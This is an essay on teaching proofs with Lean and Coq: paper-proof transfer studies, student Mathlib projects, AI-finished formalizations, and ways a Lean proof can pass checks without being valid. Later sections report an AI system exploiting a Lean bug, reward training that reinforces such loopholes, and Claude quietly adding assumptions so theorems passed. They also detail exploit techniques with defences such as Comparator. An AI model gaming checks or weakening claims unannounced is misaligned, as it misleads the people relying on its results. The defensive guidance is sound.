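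In weakened line-by-line comments, students merge repeated steps and use more natural words, such as "case analysis". They also write out only one of several similar cases. In the example, they would prove the case for P, then say that the case for Q is analogous and list exactly what changes.

The last style before the textbook proof is the structure faithful proof, which is written in prose but keeps the branching of a Coq proof. Students can write it without a Coq proof to copy from. Bullets mark where each case starts, and nearly every step is mentioned, although its justification may be only a hint. A textbook proof drops the bullets, and the writer has to decide which case deserves attention and what a reader can fill in.

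At each stage, the students have less to check their work against. Coq checks every command, and students can compare each comment with the command beside it, but a structure faithful proof gives them only its outline as a guide. Böhne and Kreitz deliberately withdraw feedback gradually, an approach they describe as new, and hope that students will learn to do without it. Trainee theorists need to learn this too, since Lean will not check their arguments at a whiteboard.

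The Potsdam exam reused two of the Hamburg exercises, so a comparison is possible.

| Exam task (average share of marks) | Hamburg 2016 | Potsdam 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem of arithmetic in Coq | 78% | 84% |
| Textbook version of that proof | 53% | 56% |
| Textbook proof from scratch | 38% | 53% |

The improvement from 38% to 53% is encouraging, but only nine students took the Potsdam exam, and they may have been better than the Hamburg class. Translating a Coq proof into textbook style, which the three stages train most directly, hardly improved. Some students could not begin a textbook proof. The class rated the course's usefulness between low and medium. Böhne and Kreitz blame clashes with other exams for some of this, and point out that the students also did poorly on one of the Coq exercises.

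A few students said that the gap between structure faithful and textbook proofs was still too wide. For structure faithful proofs, the theorem was already formal or had an obvious formal version, while some textbook exercises left students to formalize it themselves. Newcomers to alignment theory will have to do this more often than computer science students, because they usually start from a loosely worded claim about agents. Böhne and Kreitz found that most teaching papers on proof assistants did not discuss the relation to ordinary proofs, and they call both the difficulty and the value of transfer "extremely underestimated".

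### Massot and Macbeth: making Lean more like paper

Another option is to change the proof assistant. Patrick Massot teaches a course on logic and proof at Orsay, near Paris, to about 60 able first-year students of mathematics and computer science. They spend twelve two-hour sessions in a computer lab, mostly on ε and δ proofs about limits and continuity. For two years the course used ordinary Lean. Massot (2025) reports in *Teaching mathematics using Lean* that the students liked it, but that the transfer to paper was "disappointing".

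Massot puts much of the blame on Lean's syntax, which looks more like programming than mathematics. He wrote Verbose Lean, a library that lets students type their proofs in a restricted form of English or French. *Teaching Mathematics Using Lean and Controlled Natural Language* (Massot, 2024) gives the same proof in Lean's usual syntax and in Verbose Lean. The theorem states that if a function f is continuous at a point and a sequence of numbers approaches that point, then the values of f along the sequence approach the value of f at the point.

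| Step | Ordinary Lean | Verbose Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Take any positive ε | `intro ε ε_pos` | `Fix ε > 0` |
| Get a δ from the continuity of f | `rcases hf ε ε_pos with ⟨δ, δ_pos, Hf⟩` | `By hf applied to ε using that ε > 0 we get δ ...` |
| Propose N as the required number | `use N` | `Let's prove that N works ...` |
| Finish | `exact Hu n n_ge` | `We conclude by Hu applied to n using that n ≥ N` |

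The longer version is harder to type and just as rigid as any programming language. Massot accepts this because he wants proofs that are easy to carry over to paper. If a student gets stuck on the wording, a `help` command suggests next lines. Massot did not observe students using it constantly instead of thinking, though he had reason to fear they would.

The wording also enforces a distinction between stating a fact, proving it and using it. Mathematicians often write "there exists δ such that ..." and then refer to δ on the next line, although they have only stated that such a number exists, not picked one. In Verbose Lean, "we get δ such that" picks one. Similarly, many lecturers write the implication arrow, as in "P implies Q", when they mean "P, therefore Q", which also states that P is true. An expert can tell which one a colleague means, but a beginner may not be able to.

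Massot also wants students to notice which steps are safe. Fixing an arbitrary ε at the start of a continuity proof commits the writer to nothing, but proposing a particular N is risky because a bad choice can leave an unprovable goal. Blackboard proofs tend to hide this difference because the lecturer already knows which N will work.

Heather Macbeth, then at Fordham University in New York, took a different route with a class of 20, most of whom had taken only calculus. In her slides, Macbeth (2023), in *A “calculation-heavy” introduction to proof, with support from Lean*, says that she put her effort into making the sequence of goal states match the steps of the written proof. One of her exercises is to show that if 5 divides 3n, then 5 divides n. Since 3n = 5x for some whole number x, the written solution runs:

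n = 2(3n) − 5n = 2(5x) − 5n = 5(2x − n)

The Lean solution has the same three equalities, each with a short justification, such as `ring` for algebra or `rw` for substitution. Macbeth wrote some of the tactics for the course herself. She withheld powerful ones such as `linarith`, which proves many inequalities automatically, because beginners have no feel for how it works. She accepts that her version of Lean is worse than the standard one for discovering proofs, because it makes students write something close to a finished text.

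A typical class began with 25 minutes at the blackboard, after which Macbeth did the same problems in Lean and the students worked in pairs. For homework, they solved each problem twice, once in Lean and once on paper, for equal marks. Traditional written exams counted for 55% of the final mark, so students who could prove things only with Lean's help could lose much of their mark.

Macbeth observed that students learned induction and disproofs faster than before. Most also mastered intricate calculations with inequalities and remainders, which they had not done when she taught without Lean. Even weaker students began to use words such as "hypothesis" and "witness" in conversation. But some could solve the induction problems only with Lean as a "crutch", and she was content with that. She gave so much individual help that she doubts one Lean expert could support more than about 20 students.

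Macbeth and Massot compare their classes with their memory of earlier ones. They have good reasons for their redesigns, and Massot at least reports that his first attempt failed, but neither gives figures for how much the redesign improved proofs on paper.

### Newer studies, from 2024 to 2026

Tran Minh and colleagues looked for such figures in their 2025 survey. They discuss Thoma and Iannone's study and Böhne and Kreitz's stages in relation to the effect on written proofs. They know of no systematic study that compares proof assistants for teaching.

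*Using the proof assistant Lean in undergraduate mathematics classrooms* (Hanna, Larvor and Yan, 2024) describes three undergraduates who, after ten weekly seminars, proved in Lean that "not not P" implies P, talking through their reasoning as they worked. They produced five different proofs. One student, Ava, split the problem into the cases where P is true and where P is false, and Hanna and colleagues suspect she did so because she knew Lean had a tactic for it. The study is good evidence that Lean leaves students room to experiment. It cannot show whether the skill carries over to proofs on paper, because the students did no comparable task on paper and there was no comparison group. They had also already learned to prove this statement on paper in their courses.

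*The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) does have a control group. Waterproof is a teaching version of Coq in which students type restricted English, much as they do in Verbose Lean. At Utrecht University in the Netherlands, two of the seven parallel groups on a first-year course could use it. Pim Otte taught one, and Johan Commelin, who had led the formalization of Scholze's theorem, taught the other. Of the 80 students in the study, 16 completed at least five exercises in Waterproof, 18 were in the same two groups but used it little or not at all, and 46 were in the other groups.

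In the second week, everyone took a quiz on paper, and the researchers counted the steps in each proof. The model solution explicitly introduces six cases and three specific objects, as in "Choose y = 14".

| Average per student | Active users | Same classrooms, little or no use | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases announced | 4.31 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Specific objects named | 2.31 | 1.41 | 1.48 |

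The teachers' own style is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because students in the same classrooms who barely used Waterproof wrote much like the control group. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection might explain it. The quiz grades are less encouraging. Students who had done more Waterproof exercises scored slightly higher after the researchers controlled for school grades and a pretest, but the effect was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10).

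Otte and colleagues also print one active user's proof from the final exam. It is in Dutch but follows the pattern of Waterproof's English, and the student even confirms in brackets that a chosen object belongs to the right set. The researchers take this as a sign that the student had done more than imitate. The proof shows that a student can keep a habit when moving to paper and to another language, but a student could have that habit without understanding why the check is needed.

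A failure at the University of Michigan may be the most useful result for anyone designing exercises. *Hazel Prover* (Keenan, Kheterpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof assistant for induction proofs about short programs. A typical theorem states that if a program repeats every item in a list, the new list is twice as long. The original version highlighted in green each expression that could be calculated one step further, and a double click carried out the step. Twenty-five undergraduates used it for their homework in the autumn of 2025.

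Most students found the proof assistant easier than paper. But in the written exam, the class did worse than earlier classes on almost every part of the induction question, and many left the main step blank. In a survey, 48% said they could complete exercises by clicking randomly.

The team then removed the green highlights. Students had to select an expression themselves and type what it turns into, and the program only checked the answer. When 16 graduate students used this version the following winter, the share who said they could get by with random clicks fell to 15%. Their scores on the same exam question were close to those of the classes that had learned on paper.

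Keenan and colleagues are too confident in saying they can now pinpoint which features support transfer, because graduate students might have done better with either version. Still, their answers to other exam questions suggested that they were not much stronger than the undergraduates, and the explanation fits what happened elsewhere. The student in Zurich lost exam time on the algebra that `simp` normally did, and Macbeth withheld `linarith` to prevent something similar. Trainees who want to write better proofs on paper should probably work out a step by hand before calling a tactic for it, if they will later have to do that step without one.

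## Student projects that add to shared Lean libraries

Some students write proofs for Mathlib or join a team that is formalizing a published theorem. Other people then build on their work, whereas course exercises have known solutions and nobody needs the students' proofs after the term ends. The students get feedback from Lean, which checks each proof within moments, as it does in a course, and later from an experienced user, who reads the code and decides whether it belongs in the library.

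### Cutting a proof into small jobs

A team usually starts with a blueprint, a very detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language. The team divides the argument into definitions and small lemmas and records which earlier ones each relies on. According to *LeanArchitect* (2026), the name "blueprint" comes from leanblueprint, Patrick Massot's program for turning these records into a dependency chart. Someone then types the statements into Lean with `sorry` in place of each proof, so if lemma C depends on A and B, one volunteer can prove C while two others are still working on A and B.

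*Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) describes a typical project. The organizers first worked out every step on paper and listed what Mathlib lacked. Then they announced the project on the Lean community's chat server, where volunteers claimed tasks and reported progress. A color-coded chart showed which lemmas had proofs, which were ready for someone to try and which still lacked prerequisites. The team also found a small gap in the blueprint and some wrong constants. Most projects are fairly small. Among the 53 open-source blueprints that *DAPS* (2026) covers, the median has 35 definitions and results, and the largest has 525.

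Writing a blueprint doesn't require knowing Lean. *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021) was formalized by its first author, who had never used Lean before starting in January 2022 and finished with a collaborator that July. An appendix describes the blueprint as a very helpful intermediate step. It spelled out many "obvious" steps that the paper had skipped and put some proofs in a more convenient order. A trainee theorist could write a blueprint of their own draft and bring a mentor a chart of its lemmas with the doubtful ones marked.

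The same division of labor limits what a volunteer learns. Tao admires how contributors can prove a lemma "without necessarily fully understanding the global proof structure". That makes recruiting easy, but a volunteer could contribute for months and still be unable to explain why the main theorem is true.

### What reviewers send back

To add to Mathlib, a contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the library. Servers compile the code, and if it builds, the contributor can expect a human review within a few weeks, according to Mathlib's guide to contributing. Anyone may comment, but only a maintainer can give final approval. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports around 30 maintainers and about 1,500 open pull requests.

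Programs called linters also check the code automatically. One flags any assumption that a proof never uses, a sign that the theorem may hold more generally than its author thought. For example, a trainee might learn that their proof never used the assumption that an agent is perfectly rational.

Human reviewers look for things that neither Lean nor a linter can judge. The maintainers' slogan, in Mathlib's statement of its values, is that "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point". That statement and Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* give many reasons to send back code that compiles:

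| Problem | What a reviewer may ask for |
|---|---|
| A definition does not mean what its author intended | A corrected definition, with lemmas that show how it behaves |
| A new definition has no lemmas about it | Basic lemmas, so that others can use it without unpacking it |
| A theorem assumes too much or concludes too little | Weaker assumptions or a stronger conclusion |
| Mathlib already has the result, perhaps in a more general form | Use of the existing version |
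| A proof is long or hard to follow | Smaller lemmas, comments or a simpler argument |
| The code is in the wrong file or imports too much | A better location |
| Names, comments or layout break the conventions | Renaming and tidying |

Some of this feedback is useful outside Mathlib too. In one of the guide's examples, a contributor had proved a theorem in algebra with a ten-line induction. The reviewer asked, "is there really no good way of using `Algebra.adjoin_le` here?" A new proof using it took three lines. A good supervisor asks the same sort of question about a proof on paper. Other comments matter only within Mathlib, such as the advice to rename `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1` to `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`.

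The maintainers regard review as "an educational tool" and believe that most contributors probably learned their skills through it. They also write that what newcomers learn from review is often worth more than the code they submit. Since there are never enough reviewers, many refuse to review a pull request unless its author is human.

AI systems cannot easily take over the reviewing. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,687 contributions that compiled in an earlier version but changed before Mathlib accepted them, though some of the changes may have been the contributor's own idea. They also tested whether AI systems could tell acceptable code from code that compiled but wasn't ready. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly approved 92% of the acceptable versions but recognized only 12% of those that weren't ready. A learner would get little useful feedback from a reviewer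 that approves nearly everything, though newer models may well do better.

### Three definitions of a scheme

In late 2017 and early 2018, Buzzard and two first-year undergraduates, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, defined schemes in Lean. This was the first ambitious project to come out of Buzzard's Thursday evenings at Imperial. A scheme is a basic object of modern algebraic geometry, a space built by gluing together simpler pieces called affine schemes. Each piece comes from a ring, a system like the whole numbers in which one can add, subtract and multiply. According to *Schemes in Lean* (Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), nobody had tried to define schemes in any proof assistant before.

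Computer scientists in the Lean community were skeptical. Lean had accepted the definition, but nobody had proved anything about it, so it could easily contain a mistake. They suggested proving a theorem about schemes as a test. The team chose to prove that every affine scheme is a scheme, which sounds too trivial to need a proof. It was an unusually large example of a sanity-check lemma, a result that someone proves only to test that a definition behaves as intended.

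The trouble came from two number systems that mathematicians treat as equal. Extending the whole numbers to allow division by 2, and then also by 3, gives the same system as allowing division by 6 from the start. But in Lean these were two separate constructions, and a theorem about one did not apply to the other. The team had to prove that the two systems matched and that the match respected all the maps between them. One line in the online textbook they were following took several hundred lines of Lean.

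Ramon Fernández Mir, a master's student under Buzzard, rewrote the definition from scratch in 2018–19. His version used three properties that any system of this kind must have, proposed by the mathematician Neil Strickland, instead of one fixed construction. Both systems in the example have these properties, so a theorem that follows from them applies to both. The team expected to struggle with the central lemma again, but the textbook's proof used only those three properties. The new approach saved hundreds of lines. Kim Morrison later led a third version, based on more abstract mathematics, which went into Mathlib.

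Alignment theorists face the same choice when they define an agent. They can fix one construction, such as a program that maximizes a particular function, or list the properties that their theorems need. The Imperial students learned that listing properties worked better after they tried to use a fixed construction in Lean, which made its drawbacks obvious.

### A week in London and a summer in Indiana

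Four years later, Buzzard tried a much shorter format, bringing about 30 undergraduates to Imperial for a week at the end of September. In *Xena summer workshop 2022*, Buzzard (2022) writes that he had £30,000 and a further $10,000 and suspects he spent all of it, which would be roughly £1,300 per student. Students applied by mid-July, and those he accepted received free accommodation and travel within the UK. Applications also came from the United States, Korea and mainland Europe. Some students he accepted from countries such as Turkey and Peru could not get visas in the eight weeks available.

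Each morning Buzzard wrote Lean live for two hours, mostly on topics the students had suggested. In the afternoons the students worked in groups of four, each with a project leader who had prepared a task, and at four o'clock a PhD student gave a more advanced talk. Buzzard's account mentions no finished formalization, and he produced no lecture notes or videos. In his experience, many students work on such a project for a week and then forget it. The students told him how much they enjoyed meeting each other, so the workshop may have been more valuable for recruiting people than for teaching them.

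A summer is long enough for a student to finish something, though it may not be what they planned. In *Mastering Lean*, Goodwin (2025) describes a research project at Indiana University that she began with no programming experience. She planned to formalize the theorem that π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. She spent two weeks learning the proof and two more on the Natural Number Game and the start of a textbook, *Mathematics in Lean*. Then she and her mentor discovered that someone else had already formalized the theorem in a pull request not yet merged into Mathlib.

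Goodwin then completed 160 exercises from the textbook. She and her mentor also formalized Abel's binomial theorem, which is related to the formula for expanding (x + y)ⁿ, and submitted it to Mathlib for review. Mathlib is so large that she had trouble finding existing theorems in it. Unless she already had a plan, she would try `simp` first, then commands that search for applicable theorems. She sometimes wrote the proof out on paper to see what she needed, but only after those failed.

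Her report recommends Lean to other undergraduates because it gave her practice with many kinds of proof. But she warns that someone with little experience of ordinary proofs might become a worse writer if they learn from Lean alone. The studies in Hamburg and Michigan suggest she is right to worry.

### Teams with AI assistants in Washington

At the University of Washington, students now do this kind of work with AI systems from the start. In its winter project list, the Math AI Lab (2026) asks students for at least five hours of work a week on top of two 90-minute meetings. Each team aims for a publication or a significant open-source contribution, such as one to Mathlib. The formalization teams use tools such as Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Most of these teams require students to know some Lean before they join.

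The projects range from formalizing a single theorem about fractals to formalizing whole undergraduate textbooks on numerical analysis. According to the Math AI Lab's spring list, the textbook team planned to build its own AI agent and gradually automate more of the work. Students on such a team probably learn more about managing an AI system than about proving theorems, though that may be what they want.

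Two summer projects listed by the University of Washington (2026) look more useful for a trainee theorist. In one, AI agents formalize research-level conjectures, and people then grade every formal statement as faithful, uncertain or unfaithful. The grading gives practice in judging whether a formal statement matches the original conjecture, without the distraction of a proof. In the other, a small team learns commutative algebra by formalizing one fundamental result, and plans a larger contribution to Mathlib in the autumn. The lists describe plans, with little about results and nothing about what students learned.

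### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

The best-documented case of an AI system finishing students' work is the Sphere Packing Project. According to its maintainers, Sidharth Hariharan, an Imperial undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, met Maryna Viazovska after a lecture by Buzzard in November 2023. Viazovska had proved in 2016 that the E8 lattice is the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions, and Hariharan wanted to learn the proof from her by formalizing it.

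They started in early 2024, and Viazovska wrote the first blueprint herself. Gareth Ma, a third-year undergraduate at Warwick, formalized much of the basic theory. Hariharan wrote his master's thesis on the "magic" function at the center of the proof, whose properties limit how dense any packing can be. In June 2025 the team opened the project to everyone, and from October volunteers met weekly for "packathons".

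To formalize the proof in Lean, the team had to make decisions that the original could leave open. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the magic function involves integrals along paths between points in the complex plane. On paper the exact path doesn't matter, because every suitable path gives the same answer, but in Lean the team had to specify one. They chose paths with right angles because Mathlib had the relevant theorem only for rectangles.

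In autumn 2025, the start-up Math, Inc. told the team that its AI system, Gauss, had filled 30 of the project's `sorry` gaps, including an integral that had held the team up for months. The company contributed some of these proofs and then stopped writing. On January 30, 2026, its chief executive met Hariharan and his PhD supervisor, Jeremy Avigad, in Pittsburgh and told them that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof. The work had taken five days and expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, which a later pass cut to 60,000.

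Gauss had a great deal of human work to build on. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) credits the team with the blueprint and many definitions and theorems that Mathlib lacked. People had also written the formal statement of the main theorem. In the discussion that followed the announcement (Hariharan, Browning and colleagues, *Discussion for Autoformalization*, 2026), Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that Gauss had received no mathematical hints beyond this material.

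The team checked that Gauss had not changed any of their definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. The definitions are short, but a small error could make them wrong. A packing consists of a set of centers and a positive number r, with every two centers at least r apart. Another definition puts a ball of radius r/2 around each center. If someone had typed r instead of r/2, the balls could overlap, and Lean would still have accepted the definition.

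### What the students gained and lost

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants, mostly early in their careers, had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work. "We were simply two curious people who wanted to learn something," Hariharan said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. The team had planned for a student to write an undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. Poiroux replied that he and his colleagues, in their excitement, "didn't fully consider the consequences".

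Still, Hariharan had already finished his thesis. Another contributor, Tito Sacchi of the University of Pavia, had led the formalization of one of the project's formulas and was about to start a bachelor's thesis under Viazovska. There was also plenty left to do. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long and others of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss had introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them and repeated arguments that a person would have turned into a reusable lemma. Cleaning this up is good practice in reading and generalizing, though many students would probably rather prove something new.

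The risk that someone else will finish a student's project first has since grown. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in the autumn of 2026, with about fourteen million lines of Lean. A project that is worthwhile only if nobody else finishes first is now a poor choice for a student. Goodwin lost her target to another person but still learned a proof and a good deal of Lean.

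Experienced formalizers have responded by defending the slower work. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes formalization that clarifies every step of an argument from just getting code that verifies the result, and urges people to learn Lean themselves. Nuccio (2026), in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*, argues that formalizing mathematics makes people understand it better. Both papers are by people who enjoy formalizing, but the schemes and sphere-packing projects do include cases where someone had to settle a detail that a paper had left vague.

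The evidence that students keep these skills is weaker. Finished code shows that Fernández Mir could design a good definition and that Ma's groundwork could support a large proof, but not how much of that ability they already had. Bottoni and colleagues compared marks in Zurich, but those students were taking a course, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for library contributors. A researcher could use pull request histories to compare contributors' first and tenth submissions, counting how often reviewers had to correct a definition or remove a needless assumption and leaving out comments about names and layout. Only persistent contributors reach a tenth submission, so the comparison would have to follow the same people over time.

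Mathlib's reviewers consider whether a contribution is within the library's scope and likely to be used. They could accept a general lemma about probability from a trainee alignment theorist, but probably not a new definition of a goal-directed agent. Alignment theory would need its own library and reviewers, and until it has them, trainees who formalize their own ideas will mostly get feedback from Lean alone.

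## How a proof can pass Lean's check without being valid or understood

A trainee who gets feedback from Lean alone needs to know what Lean can miss. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published an extreme example, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof fits in a screenshot and has two blue ticks beside it, which Lean's editor shows when the kernel has accepted a theorem. But the argument is about a string of text and has nothing to do with powers of whole numbers.

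### How a string of text "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem

The trick depends on `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that cuts a slice out of a string. Like many Lean functions, it has a logical definition, which proofs use, and faster compiled code, which running programs use. The two should always give the same result. But for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, far past the end of the string, the definition gives the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string.

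Compiled code normally plays no part in a proof. The exception is native evaluation, which Lean offers for long calculations. Suppose a trainee wants to check a claim about each of a million small games. The kernel might take hours to work through the definitions, so the tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation, runs it and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. Trail of Bits applied both methods to the string "a truly marvelous proof", Fermat's description of the proof he never wrote down:

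1. By the logical definition, the slice is the empty string.
2. By native evaluation, the same slice is "a truly marvelous proof".
3. The empty string therefore equals a string of 23 characters, which Lean can also prove is false.

Anyone who has a contradiction can prove anything. In Lean, `¬P` ("not P") is short for `P → False`, where `False` is a proposition that has no proof. Since an implication is a function, applying a proof of `¬P` to a proof of P gives a proof of `False`. The last step is a case analysis. To prove Q from some object, a user has to deal with every way of building that object, and since there is no way of building a proof of `False`, there are no cases to deal with. The whole argument takes one line:

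```
theorem anything (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hNot : ¬P) : Q := by
  exact (hNot hP).elim
```

Neither assumption mentions Q, so Q could be Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation or the claim that every AI system is safe.

The kernel correctly checked that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from an axiom about the slice, but that axiom was false because the compiled code was wrong. The command `#print axioms` exposed the trick by listing Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which records the result of the native evaluation.

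Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself within five days. In *A better Lean checker* (2025), a discussion Jason Rute started on the Lean community's chat server, Niels Voss had already warned that Lean contains hundreds of these compiled replacements and that they were very unlikely to all be correct.

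### Loopholes that an honest trainee might use

Trainees are much more likely to leave a `sorry` in an early lemma and forget it than to ask for a slice at an extremely large position. The Lean Language Reference warns that the blue ticks still appear beside a later theorem that depends on the unfinished lemma, because the kernel treats the missing proof as an axiom.

Trainees can also add axioms of their own. Someone modeling an agent whose losses stay below 100 might type this:

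```
axiom loss_bound : ∀ n : Nat, n < 100

theorem oops : 500 < 100 := loss_bound 500
```

The author meant to assume that every loss is below 100, but wrote an axiom that every natural number is. The axiom is false, so a proof that uses it does not establish its theorem, even if nobody states anything as absurd as `oops`. `#print axioms oops` would list `loss_bound`. It is usually better to write such an assumption into the theorem itself, where a reader can see it and it cannot affect any other theorem.

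Native evaluation has legitimate uses, and The Lean Language Reference describes well-tested tactics that rely on it as generally trustworthy. But a proof that uses native evaluation depends on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Independent checkers cannot repeat the calculation because they have no access to the compiler. If a claim about a finite model is small enough, a trainee should use plain `decide`, which does the calculation without compiled code.

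An axiom list does not catch every trick. Rute showed that a file can change the meaning of a familiar symbol. A version of the example is:

```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem surprise : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The top line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication. The theorem then means that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, but it still appears on screen as `1 + 0 = 0`. The proof needs no suspicious axiom, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

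Something like this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Shortly before Rute wrote, an AI system from the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced proofs that exploited a bug in Lean. The proofs used ordinary tactics, but the bug stopped the theorem from reaching the kernel. Companies train such systems by rewarding them for proofs that pass, so a system that finds a loophole by chance will learn to use it again.

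### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Rute proposed an official tool that would compare a submitted proof with a statement from a trusted source, and listed grading students among its uses. The Lean team has since built one. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, explains that it takes two files. The challenge file contains the statement and its definitions, with `sorry` in place of the proof. For the example from the start, it would be:

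```
theorem detach (P Q : Prop) : P → (P → Q) → Q := by
  sorry
```

The solution file contains the same theorem with a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, a closed environment that stops code in the solution from tampering with the challenge. It then checks that the two statements and all the definitions they depend on match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. The redefined plus sign fails this test because the plus sign in the challenge file still means ordinary addition.

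Comparator offers much less protection when the challenge leaves a definition to the solver. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge that asks whether a conjecture is true. The solver has to supply a proposition and prove that it is equivalent to the conjecture. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Trainee alignment theorists often write their own definitions, so Comparator's result means little until a person has read and approved them.

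The Lean Language Reference arranges the available checks from the easiest to the most thorough:

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks | The kernel has accepted this proof | An earlier result may contain `sorry` or rest on a false axiom |
| `#print axioms` | A list of every axiom behind the theorem | A symbol may have a new meaning, or code may have bypassed the kernel |
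| `lean4checker --fresh` | A second run of the stored proofs through the kernel | A symbol may have a new meaning, or someone may have doctored the stored files |
| `lake comparator --paranoid` | A comparison with the trusted statement, and several independent kernels | The trusted statement may be wrong, or all the kernels may share a bug |

### When the kernel itself is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean's check because of a bug in the kernel itself. It was written with help from AI and contained no `sorry`. (The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, leads every positive whole number to 1.) De Moura wrote a postmortem, which skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. The kernel did not check part of the definition of certain data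 types, and an ill-formed expression there was enough to prove `False`. The Lean team posted a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), this bug could also let a false proof pass Comparator. Nanoda, an independent kernel, did not have the bug. But Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had only just fixed.

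Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists several more bugs that the Lean team had fixed, including a second that affected Comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, describes three more ways to prove `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. One of them overflows a counter in the computer's memory, which requires at least 18 gigabytes of free RAM.

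All three of Selsam's exploits need a deliberately constructed input, and Kumar's bug was reachable only through code that sends definitions straight to the kernel. A trainee who types ordinary tactics is very unlikely to run into such a bug and far more likely to have a wrong definition. The risk is greater with proofs from AI systems, which have become good at finding these bugs, but using up-to-date software and checking proofs with more than one kernel reduces it a good deal.

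### What a mentor should run

Before accepting a trainee's file, a mentor should open it in a plain text editor and read the main theorem and its definitions. If the trainee wrote the proof by hand, the mentor can then build the project in a current version of Lean, look for errors and warnings, and run `#print axioms` on the main theorem. Only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` should appear. The trainee should finish anything that depends on `sorryAx`, move any axioms they declared into the theorem's assumptions, and justify any axiom with `_native` in its name. These checks take a few minutes and are probably enough for a draft.

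If an AI system wrote part of the proof and nobody has reviewed it, the mentor should use Comparator. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately malicious ones. The mentor copies the approved statement and definitions into a challenge file and runs `lake comparator --paranoid`. The mentor should do both before opening the trainee's file in Lean on the same computer, because opening a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which could alter the challenge.

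A program supervising many trainees could automate this. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* marks homework by checking each proof against the instructor's statement and confirms its results with Comparator. An instructor can also forbid particular axioms, such as the axiom of choice, in an exercise.

*From Agents to Axioms* describes a similar system for a library of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can generalize from examples. Over about 62 hours in May 2026, AI agents proposed 67 changes, of which 60 were accepted. A change could be accepted only if the library still built and the axiom audit found no problems. These checks are a good way to keep false axioms out of a shared library, but they would not catch a definition that doesn't match the intended concept.

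### Two days with Claude and a paper on rounding

A file can pass all of these checks even if the trainee who submitted it doesn't understand any of the proof. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a blog post from UW PLSE, a programming languages group at the University of Washington, describes how much a person can hand over to an AI system. In March 2026, the student who wrote it had submitted a paper on computer arithmetic with handwritten proofs of eight theorems. The student wanted to know whether the theorems were correct before replying to the reviewers, but had taken only one course on proof assistants and hadn't enjoyed using them.

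Six of the theorems concerned double rounding. For example, 1.46 rounds to 1, but rounding it to one decimal place first gives 1.5, which rounds to 2. The student gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper and asked for a plan to translate all of it into Lean, including the definitions and proofs. The student reviewed the plan, told Claude to follow it step by step, and watched it work.

In less than an hour, Claude had proved the two theorems that were not about double rounding, one of them with a small change, and a couple of the other six. It soon proved three more, and the work seemed almost finished. Then the student noticed that Claude had added assumptions to some of the theorems. Lean still accepted the proofs, because a theorem with an extra assumption is still a theorem, though a weaker one than the paper claimed.

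The student asked Claude to remove the assumptions. Claude tried to derive them from the paper's own assumptions, got stuck several times and finally produced a counterexample. The fault was in the paper, where the student's definition of rounding to odd left some corner cases open. This method picks whichever neighboring number has an odd last digit. A coauthor helped to repair the definition, but Claude soon found another counterexample, in formats with only one digit of precision. With one binary digit, the neighbors 2 and 4 are both written with the digit 1, so the rule does not determine which one to pick.

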